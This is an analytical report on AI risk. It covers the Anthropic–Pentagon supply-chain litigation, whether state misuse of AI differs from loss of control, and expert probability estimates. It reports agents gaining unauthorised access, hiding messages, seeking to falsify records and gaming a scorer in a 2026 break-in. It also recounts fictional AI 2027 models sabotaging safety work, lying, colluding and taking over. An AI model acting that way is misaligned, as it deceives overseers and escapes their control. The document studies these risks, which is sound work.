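Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and challenges under each are heard in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in the Northern District of California, suspended the wider ban and the designation under one of the laws. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

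The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran. The Pentagon had kept using Anthropic's models in that war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

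In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting. She based the finding of retaliation partly on timing. The private talks had stayed polite for months, and nobody raised a supply chain risk until the press had reported the disagreement. The ban came the day after Amodei's public statement.

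She also thought the government's later behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model particularly good at finding security flaws in software. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which applied here, covers interference by "any person", while the law in Lin's case refers to an "adversary". The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic was hostile. It held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could restrict military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. It also found that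 Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it spoke out, and that the lack of prior notice was a harmless error.

The courts also described the evidence differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority relied on the CDC refusals and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Lin had found only a remark by an unnamed executive, with nothing to show whether it concerned Claude's abilities, the law or ethics. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the second law also required malicious intent.

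| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does the supplier have to be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

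The designation under the second law therefore remained in force in late 2026, and the Pentagon could still tell contractors to stop using Claude in their work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

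In a 20 November television interview quoted by Freedom Bunker, Michael still called Anthropic a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

### How commentators saw the dispute

Many commentators treated the dispute as a question of free speech or government contracting. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) called the designation "punishment, not policy" and said that disagreeing with the government isn't subversion. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warned that the government could now use a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. On that reading,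 the government can pressure a developer without ordering it to build anything or showing that it acted in bad faith.

Most of the outside groups that filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit backed Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, and employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. Rozenshtein, who analysed the Defense Production Act, and the Institute for Progress also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Thayer filed the only brief listed as supporting the government before the September ruling.

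Thayer's think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). On this view, AI safety arguments helped the government's case. If a developer says its models are dangerous and hard to understand, a government can reply that it shouldn't depend on them.

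Judges raised similar ideas at the appeals court hearing in May. Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). AI safety researchers have long made the same points. Katsas and Rao later formed the majority that ruled for the Pentagon.

But if unpredictability makes a model a security risk, then OpenAI's models, which the Pentagon bought, are a risk too. Unpredictability is also a strange reason to demand fewer limits on how the military may use AI. The majority also had other grounds, including Claude's past refusals, so the safety arguments weren't the government's whole case.

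The government's actions could still make developers more cautious about what they say. If a company's warnings about its own models can help the government exclude it, other companies have a reason to keep quiet about similar problems. In a brief to the federal court for the Northern District of California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that these actions would discourage open debate among the people who best understand how AI could be misused.

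## Is state misuse a separate threat model from loss of control?

OpenAI used the term "warning shot" for the 2026 Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, used the same term for the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that year, in which the government pressed the developer to drop its limits. Researchers disagree about whether events like these are signs of one danger or two.

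### Four positions

One view is that state misuse is separate from loss of control, because developers could solve misalignment completely and still leave it untouched. An obedient AI workforce would pursue whatever goals its masters chose. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, takes this view. It ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem in the world and lists the concentration of power among a few humans as another problem of its own. Barak also separates them in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*

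Others place state misuse under a broader heading. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside classify it as malicious use, while Stead and Hobbs classify it as power concentration. Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration as a situation in which one actor or a small group uses power gained through AI to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. One way to gain that power is to seize control of AI systems through "policy, force or coercion".

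The head of government who commandeers a developer and stays in office after losing an election meets the first part of this definition and, at least within his own country, the second. Whether he meets the third depends on whether anyone can still remove him. State misuse can be a form of power concentration and still be separate from loss of control, so this position conflicts with the first one only if AI takeover also counts as power concentration.

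Some researchers doubt that anyone can draw a firm line between human and AI takeover. Rose Hadshar, who works at Forethought and helped write its report on AI-enabled coups, reports two of their objections in *New 80k problem profile*. The first is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so observers would struggle to tell which was in charge. The second is that even if this became clear later, most of the value of the future would be lost either way. Hadshar herself treats the distinction as a spectrum.

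Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and says that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", according to the broadcaster TVW. He reasons that AI will stand between people and nearly all the information they receive. He mainly has companies in mind, and in January he described the danger as a few of them capturing information through proprietary systems, as CFA Institute (2026) reported. A government that commandeered one of those companies would gain its influence over what citizens read, so his worry also applies to state misuse.

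According to Fortune (2026), LeCun has also called warnings about mass job losses and extinction "extremely destructive" because some high school students become depressed after reading them. That is a reason to discuss AI takeover carefully, but it has no bearing on how likely takeover is. People can worry about human power without dismissing AI takeover. A grant-maker who replied to Hadshar thought power concentration was at least as great a risk, and wasn't sure the AI safety community had been right to focus on misalignment.

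None of these writers offers a test for choosing between the positions, but it helps to ask whether the harm would still occur if the AI obeyed perfectly, whether the same measures prevent both dangers, and whether both would show the same warning signs.

### Would the harm still occur if the AI obeyed perfectly?

Suppose an AI system did exactly what its operator asked. The head of government's plan would work better, because the system would not refuse to help. An AI takeover would never begin, because no operator had asked for one. By this test, state misuse and AI takeover are clearly separate.

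The test doesn't separate state misuse from everything researchers call loss of control, because perfect obedience also wouldn't prevent the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the risk of takeover but can make state misuse easier, partly because an obedient model does more for whoever commands it. 80,000 Hours points out that people who want to seize power may also hesitate to use AI they think is misaligned, since it might turn on them. Better alignment would remove that deterrent, although the deterrent was never very reliable because it works only on people who know about the problem and take it seriously.

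Developers could try to avoid this trade-off by training models to refuse to help anyone seize power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, has a section on this. Barak shares the aim but thinks that relying on a model's character is "doomed to fail". A model would need a great deal of autonomy to stop a power grab, and he doesn't want it to have that much. He believes that Edward Snowden's leaks improved civil liberties in the United States, but he would not want an AI system that leaks classified information, and he considers it undemocratic for companies to build one.

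He also expects armed forces to insist on systems that follow clear, predictable rules, which will create pressure for models that refuse less often in classified work. The Pentagon applied such pressure when it demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of Claude, although the demand concerned the contract more than the model's training.

Barak's objection is strongest against a model that acts on its own, such as by leaking a file. A model that declines an order and lets people switch it off needs much less autonomy. It wouldn't help with the surveillance, and it wouldn't resist its operators, which reduces the risk of takeover. But this safeguard lasts only until someone retrains the model, and the head of government ordered the developer to retrain it.

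### Do the same measures prevent both?

Some measures address both state misuse and loss of control. 80,000 Hours gives the example of alignment audits, in which inspectors check a model's objectives for tampering, whether by a person or an AI system. Hadshar suggests transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends requiring several independent authorisations before military AI takes extreme action. That proposal is meant for human plotters, but it would also obstruct an AI system acting alone, provided that people give the authorisations.

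Other measures reduce one danger but increase the other. Barak describes this as a tension between control and distribution. Control can mean restricting access to the best models, limiting what researchers publish, and discouraging open models, whose weights anyone can download. Distribution can also mean making governments and laboratories disclose how they use AI. Fear of rogue AI tends to push policy towards control, while fear of a few people seizing power tends to push it towards distribution.

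| Measure | Effect on loss of control | Effect on state misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | Can reveal goals that an AI system hides | Can reveal secret loyalties, but does little against an open order |
| Stronger security for model weights | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out | Makes theft harder, but doesn't stop purchase or compulsion |
| Merging developers into one project | Reduces the pressure to rush | Leaves fewer people able to check officials |
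| More government authority over developers | Can stop an unsafe release | Gives officials more power to abuse |
| Wide access to the best models | Exposes faults sooner, but lets more people run agents without safeguards | Helps courts, journalists and opposition parties keep up |

The merger is the hardest case. A single developer with no competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours accepts this but adds that the process of concentrating power could make rivals take greater risks to avoid losing, and it considers the net effect on other AI risks unclear. It also notes that government oversight of companies may stop an executive from seizing power but help an official do so.

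Pausing AI development raises the same difficulty. A pause would give safety research time to catch up, but Barak warns that the inspections needed to enforce it could concentrate power. A pause could also protect the leading companies from competition, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. One reader nonetheless told Hadshar that a ban on superintelligence was the best remedy for power concentration. She replied that a few people might gain dangerous levels of power with less advanced AI, so a ban might have to come sooner and cover more.

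Barak wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks, and he would rely more on monitoring than on refusals, though he doesn't claim to have solved the trade-off. He gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer considering whether to use an American model. The officer may as well try if the worst he expects is a refusal, but he has much more to lose if he expects monitors to detect him and expose his plan. AI could do the monitoring, because operators can erase its memory after it reads classified files, unlike a human inspector's. Monitoring would help against a head of government only if someone outside his control ran it.

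Wide distribution can also reduce the risk of loss of control. Barak argues that failures are more likely to go unnoticed in closed environments than in a product with millions of users. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports him, since it began in internal tests that lacked the review system OpenAI uses for its commercial products. But that doesn't mean releasing the model involved would have been safer.

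The two sets of measures therefore only partly overlap. Audits and security help against both dangers, but a government that adopted only the measures against loss of control could end up with a single, well-guarded AI project commanded by a few officials.

### Would the same warning signs appear?

The signs of loss of control are in AI systems' behaviour. OpenAI's agents, for example, gained access they weren't supposed to have, sent each other messages on an unauthorised board and looked for ways to falsify records. State misuse shows up instead in what people do, such as when officials demand that a developer drop its contract terms, limit who else can use the best models or replace staff who might refuse an order. Engineers are well placed to notice signs of loss of control, while lawyers, journalists and legislators are more likely to notice signs of state misuse.

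A safety test on the head of government's model might find nothing wrong, because the model would follow instructions, report honestly on its work and allow people to shut it down. The problem would be the instructions it received only after the test.

Secret loyalties are an exception. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) of how superhuman AI could arrive, a group of executives considers hiding such a loyalty in their AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that a method for detecting misaligned thoughts would also detect hidden loyalties. This seems right, because the system conceals an aim in both cases. The method would not help against AI that openly obeys a particular leader, since there would be no concealed aim to detect.

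People who worry about different dangers can interpret the same refusal in opposite ways. The Pentagon cited Claude's refusal of some prompts from a public health agency as evidence that the military couldn't depend on Claude. Someone worried about state misuse might be reassured that a model can refuse the government.

Both kinds of sign help only if people can interpret them. Hadshar thinks people may lose this ability early, because they are deliberately deceived or because events move too fast, and would then probably fail to stop the later steps. She found surprisingly little research on how people might lose this ability.

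### Hadshar's grid

Hadshar's own way of comparing the dangers is a grid with two questions. The first is whether humans or AI systems end up with concentrated power. The second is whether they sought it deliberately or whether it emerged from competition and other pressures that nobody directed. Four cases fit roughly as follows:

| | Humans end up with power | AI systems end up with power |
|---|---|---|
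| **Someone or something seeks it** | The head of government commandeers a developer and refuses to leave office | An AI system escapes, gathers resources and disables human control |
| **It mostly emerges** | A few very rich people come to make the decisions while elections continue | A government gradually hands its work to AI until people have no influence |

The case of the rich comes from an 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar. In this scenario, voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits and are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. The case of the government is gradual disempowerment, as described by Kulveit and colleagues.

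State misuse and AI takeover are both in the grid's row for deliberate seizures of power, and they differ only in who holds the power, a head of government or an AI. State misuse has less in common with gradual disempowerment, which differs from it both in who holds power and in whether they sought it.

Hadshar treats neither line as sharp. One could decide exactly where human takeover ends and AI takeover begins, but she expects it to be more useful to treat the cases as a continuum. For example, the head of government at first makes the decisions and the AI carries them out. Later he may rely on AI to tell him which officials are disloyal and which laws to pass, until he approves nearly everything it recommends. He would still hold office, but it would be hard to say how much power he still had.

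The other line, between deliberate action and outside pressure, is blurred because most scenarios involve both. The oligarchs may have at first wanted only to run profitable companies, then paid lobbyists to protect their position. The head of government might have succeeded only because competition with a rival country had already led the army to adopt AI.

Hadshar also separates whether a loss of power is deliberate from how fast it happens. A leader can deliberately seize power over several years by weakening courts and elections. An emergent loss of power can be fast, for example if competing companies released extremely persuasive AI before people had learned to resist it. She thinks whether the loss is deliberate or emergent matters more than its speed.

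She has reservations about the grid because it groups very different dangers together, and she finds finer categories useful. It also assumes that power becomes concentrated. If many AI systems held all the power, humans would have lost it without it becoming concentrated. Her argument for spectra is therefore compatible with keeping separate threat models, as long as nobody expects every case to fit only one.

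She also doubts that power concentration by humans is obviously better than power concentration by AI, and has asked people who strongly prefer either one to explain why.

### From a rogue AI to a powerful committee

The threat can change as events unfold. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in the more hopeful one a loss of control turns into a concentration of power among humans. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation. They later said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI of this kind, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

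In the story, a US company called OpenBrain relies on a model called Agent-4 for much of its research. In September 2027 an earlier model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety work, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo about this and other warning signs, and a whistleblower leaks it. The White House, also worried that one company has become too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

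The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers isolate copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds Safer-1, which is less capable but reasons in English that people can read. Up to this point the threat is loss of control, and the government has helped to contain it.

OpenBrain loses most of its lead over China because of the slowdown. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively close five rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The projects' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the new organisation. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

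At the merger, the classification changes from loss of control to misuse. If the new AI follows orders, the important question is whose orders, and OpenBrain's rules are vague about this. Some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world. They could make the AI secretly loyal to them, but they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. A secret loyalty would also be hard to hide because Safer-1's reasoning is readable.

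Instead, the committee formalises its own power. It has 10 to 20 members, including the president, and all of them must approve any change to the AI's basic instructions. Every member can read records of how the others use the AI. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI's advice, partly out of principle and partly because someone might leak the story if it didn't.

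No one seizes power at this stage of the story, so it isn't yet a case of state misuse. It would become one if the president overrode the others and made the AI obey him. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine him reasoning that nobody voted for OpenBrain's chief executive, so an executive order would restore democratic authority. The merger helped OpenBrain build a safer model, but it removed the rival developers who could have checked whoever commanded it.

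### When rival armies' AI systems cooperate

The label can also change in the other direction. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra briefly describes how an arms race between states could end in an AI takeover:

1. **Countries come to depend on military AI.** Each needs it for protection against the others' AI. This is a structural risk, because every government is responding to its rivals and none of them wants the result.
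2. **The systems become misaligned.** American and Chinese developers train their models in broadly similar ways, and this training could give both sets of models reasons to undermine human control. The threat now includes misalignment, though the systems may still follow orders.
3. **The systems cooperate against both governments.** They don't need to share a goal. It is enough that each expects to do better with the other's help. The label changes here, from an arms race between states to an AI takeover.

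Cotra says only that this may happen, and cites the darker ending of *AI 2027* as an example. In that ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By 2028, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart have secretly agreed to support each other. Agent-5 tells American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same claim about the United States in Beijing. Both countries rush to put AI into their armed forces.

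In 2029 the two governments sign a peace deal that replaces both AI systems with a new one. The new system is supposed to help both countries flourish, but it actually serves the two systems that designed it. The following year it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Officials in this story would have misclassified the threat for about two years. They saw an arms race followed by successful diplomacy, but the takeover had already begun with the secret agreement. If a head of government had used the same military AI to cancel an election in 2028, it would have looked like a clear case of state misuse, possibly even to him.

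In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what it means for AI to gain power, what it means for humans to lose it, and under what conditions AI gaining power would cause humans to lose it. Separating these questions helps classify the mixed cases. Once armies run on AI, the systems have a kind of power, but people lose theirs only if the systems stop obeying. In the head of government's case, citizens lose power, but the AI gains no power that it uses for itself.

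Cotra's third step may not hold. Two systems with different goals would each have to trust the other to keep its promises, and the stronger one might prefer to act alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated despite having different tasks, but they were all trying to pass tests marked by the same scorer, and they didn't belong to rival armies. More competitors could also make a secret agreement harder, since each additional system might gain by exposing it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) replaces the single dominant company of *AI 2027* with three American developers within a month of each other.

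Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than stories in which one AI suddenly becomes powerful enough to take over, because its scenario relies on a series of models inside plausible institutions. He still considers the scenario unlikely, and expects warning signs if the world is heading that way.

### Could human takeover be worse?

Much of the case for treating human and AI takeover as one danger rests on the idea that they would be about equally bad. Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, questions this idea in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He compares a person or small group using AI to take over the world with an AI system taking over by itself. He presents the comparison as a rough research note and says he only leans towards its conclusion.

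He first compares the average AI model with the average person. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers reward AI models for being kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than society watches people. He thinks current models live up to human moral standards better than most humans do.

But neither the average AI system nor the average person would take over the world, so the comparison has to be between the AI systems and people that would. This could reverse the result, because the values of future AI are much more uncertain than those of humans. Suppose, for example, that the average human scores 0 for good values and the average AI system scores 1, but only those below −2 would seize power. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 for humans and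 3 for AI. The humans who would seize power then average about −2.4, and the AI systems about −3.6, even though AI systems have better values on average.

Davidson thinks this picture is misleading, because good values and a willingness to seize power are partly separate. Whether an AI system takes over depends mainly on whether it accepts correction and respects the law. Developers might fail to teach it to do these things but still teach it to care about people. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the system was disobedient but only moderate evidence that its values were bad.

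The selection effect could also be severe for humans, because people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some may be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson sees little reason for AI to be cruel for its own sake. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

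He gives several counterarguments. A ruler whose position was secure would have less reason to harm anyone. A more serious problem for his argument is that future models will probably spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. Such models might care about efficiency and solving hard problems, and create a future with almost nothing that people value.

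Davidson's critics on the forum LessWrong developed this last point in a long discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that he is right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it is hard. This reader expected it to get harder because developers increasingly train models on whether they get results. Another pointed out that such training often produces unintended goals, as when a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers. A third argued that we can learn little about a very capable system's goals from its good behaviour during training, because it would behave well whatever its goals were.

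The events of July 2026 give the critics some support. OpenAI's agents attacked another company mainly to learn how a scorer would mark their work, as one might expect of systems rewarded for results in training. But the incident is not evidence about how the same agents would treat people if they held power, or about human rulers.

The most serious objection is that loss of control is more likely than state misuse to cause extinction. Few people want to wipe out humanity, and most of what people want, whether love or obedience, requires other people. An AI system with unintended goals might have no use for humans. A dictatorship also leaves some chance that life will improve later, unlike extinction. Another reader in the discussion replied that every past ruler, including Hitler, needed other people's support, but that a dictator who could replace everyone with AI might kill most of the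 population or keep them powerless.

This reply only partly answers the objection. A dictator who could replace people might still prefer to rule them, whereas many possible AI goals would give people no role. Anyone who considers extinction far worse than other outcomes therefore has good reason to fear AI takeover more than a dictatorship, unless they think developers are very likely to instil decent values in AI. Someone who fears extreme and lasting cruelty more than death could reasonably reach Davidson's conclusion.

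The argument also covers only part of state misuse. Davidson compares rulers of the whole world, but the head of government controls one country. Other countries could shelter his opponents, and his regime might collapse. Even terrible misuse within one country would probably be easier to recover from than a worldwide takeover by humans or AI.

Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover is a reason to keep the categories separate, whether or not he is right. If human takeover would be worse, as he suggests, then making AI more obedient without limiting who can command it could lead to a worse outcome than the one it prevents. If AI takeover would be worse, as his critics argue, then preventing it deserves more effort than preventing an equally likely human takeover. A single "takeover" category would hide the difference in either case. Combining the two would do little harm if they were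 about equally bad and the same measures prevented both, but some measures, such as merging developers, can make AI takeover less likely and human takeover easier.

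## How likely do experts think each scenario is, and how much depends on the question?

Davidson compared how bad human and AI takeovers would be, but how much effort each deserves also depends on how likely it is. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to about 50%, but the questions behind them differ. Some cover five years and others a century, and some apply only if governments do nothing new or if researchers have already solved alignment.

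### A panel of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous estimates with their reasons, read each other's answers and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks, conducted in late 2025 with 272 AI experts. Each expert rated the severity only of risks in their own field. For each risk, they spread their probability across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030.

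Catastrophic harm means, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. These thresholds are hard to compare. "Authoritarian lock-in" meets the threshold for civilisation-scale damage, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also suspect that some experts focused on financial losses because they are easier to count. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe while imagining an expensive series of cyberattacks that killed very few people.

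The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm in two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The business-as-usual figure for misalignment is the pragmatic-mitigations figure plus the fall of 8 percentage points that Saeri and colleagues report.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
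|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the risks means little. They show only how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of experts. The experts could agree closely and all be wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

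The top category, "Dangerous capabilities", includes both misuse and loss of control, so its ranking doesn't show which is the greater danger. It covers AI that is good at deception, weapons design, hacking or copying itself, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or a malfunction. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only harm in which a human uses AI as a tool. A bioweapon that someone designed with AI help could fit either category, so adding the two figures would count some disasters twice. Misalignment is listed separately, but some of the same disasters presumably also contributed to the 21.5%.

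A head of government who commandeers a developer could fit under several of the 24 headings. The closest is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", whose definition covers concentrated resources and rising inequality as well as concentrated power. An expert who expected a few companies to become enormously rich while elections carried on normally could have given it a high rating, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance that someone uses AI to end a democracy.

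Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts how likely it is that at least one of the 24 risks will lead to catastrophe, and they warn against inferring a high chance because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If the catastrophes tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely single risk.

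The mitigation scenario is particularly weak for state misuse because it assumes that governments try to reduce the risks. The panel also gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a large share of the responsibility for dealing with nearly all the risks. Relying on governments makes sense for a terrorist's bioweapon, but a head of government who wants to stay in office illegally would not make the effort that the lower figure of 11% assumes. The scenario's description was deliberately brief, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

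When Saeri and colleagues let every expert choose three top concerns from the whole list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose power centralization and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Concern about power centralization therefore extends beyond the people who study it. The rankings by concern and by severity don't always match. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

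### Fewer than 25 people in control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance of a much narrower event, fewer than 25 people ending up in control of humanity's future, at about 23%. The author wrote the 26 November post for Forethought's newsletter under a forum name.

More than half of this risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by a company's own leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's government could notice its growing power and step in. Cotra's scenario, in which a company overpowers its government, depends on that check failing.

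Not everyone ranks the routes this way. When Hadshar published *New 80k problem profile*, researchers were split over whether a company chief executive or a head of state was more likely to seize power. The 23% is also one person's judgement. According to nonplus, it combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around it are wide. Using the model can't make the guesses more accurate, though it can make them consistent with each other.

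The event is also far more extreme than the running example. A head of government who stays in power in one country doesn't control humanity's future, so he would count only if his regime came to dominate the world. The chance that AI helps a leader somewhere end a democracy could be much higher than 23%.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Anyone who wants the overall chance has to allow for futures in which one of these assumptions fails:

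P(few in control) = P(few in control, if both hold) × P(both hold) + P(few in control, if not) × P(not both)

Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, researchers have a 50% chance of solving alignment. The probability of both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If such a small group could gain control only if both happen, the overall chance is 0.23 × 0.40, or about 9%.

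The second assumption is too generous. A ruler might need much less than superintelligence, or might take over with AI that is only mostly reliable. If the chance in the other futures were 5%, they would add 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 percentage points, for a total of about 12%. The inputs here are only illustrations, and the result changes a great deal with different ones:

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if it arrives | Both hold | Overall chance, if zero in other futures | Overall chance, if 5% in other futures |
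|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 2.3% | 6.8% |

Two people could accept nonplus's 23% and still reach overall estimates of human takeover that differ by a factor of seven. Optimism about alignment raises the estimate, because a small group is better able to take over with AI that obeys it. A pessimist would give a low estimate for human takeover and probably a high one for AI takeover.

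For the same reason, comparing the 23% with an ordinary estimate of AI takeover doesn't show which danger is larger. The 23% assumes solved alignment, which rules out nearly all AI takeovers. In the middle row of the table, superintelligence arrives without solved alignment in another 40% of futures. If AI took over in half of those, the chance of an AI takeover would be 20%, about twice the corresponding figure for human takeover.

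### Estimates of AI takeover

Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, helped invent a standard method of training AI models on human feedback. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he estimates a roughly even chance of an AI takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

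He bases this partly on training methods that produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Those are large differences, since the agents' interest in the scorer explains most of what they did. His argument depends on whether more capable agents would come to treat the people in charge as another obstacle to a high score.

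According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary, which appears in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), Christiano also sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This is only the chance that such a system will exist, and does not cover whether it would try to overthrow the government or whether it would succeed.

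Christiano's reasoning also connects the two dangers. Slowing down would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but he told Patel that security at the leading developers is weak. If a company held back a very powerful system for safety, someone could well steal it. A delay intended to prevent an AI takeover could then give a foreign state the means to seize power, so nobody can forecast either danger properly without making assumptions about the other.

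Unconditional forecasts tend to be much lower. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest whose participants gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. For 2030, they quote tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for AI catastrophes, defined as causing about 800 million deaths or more. The Delphi panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities covers almost the same period and is at least 60 times higher. However, the panel's threshold of 1 million deaths is about 800 times lower, and financial losses can also meet it, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

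| Estimate | What would happen | By when | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
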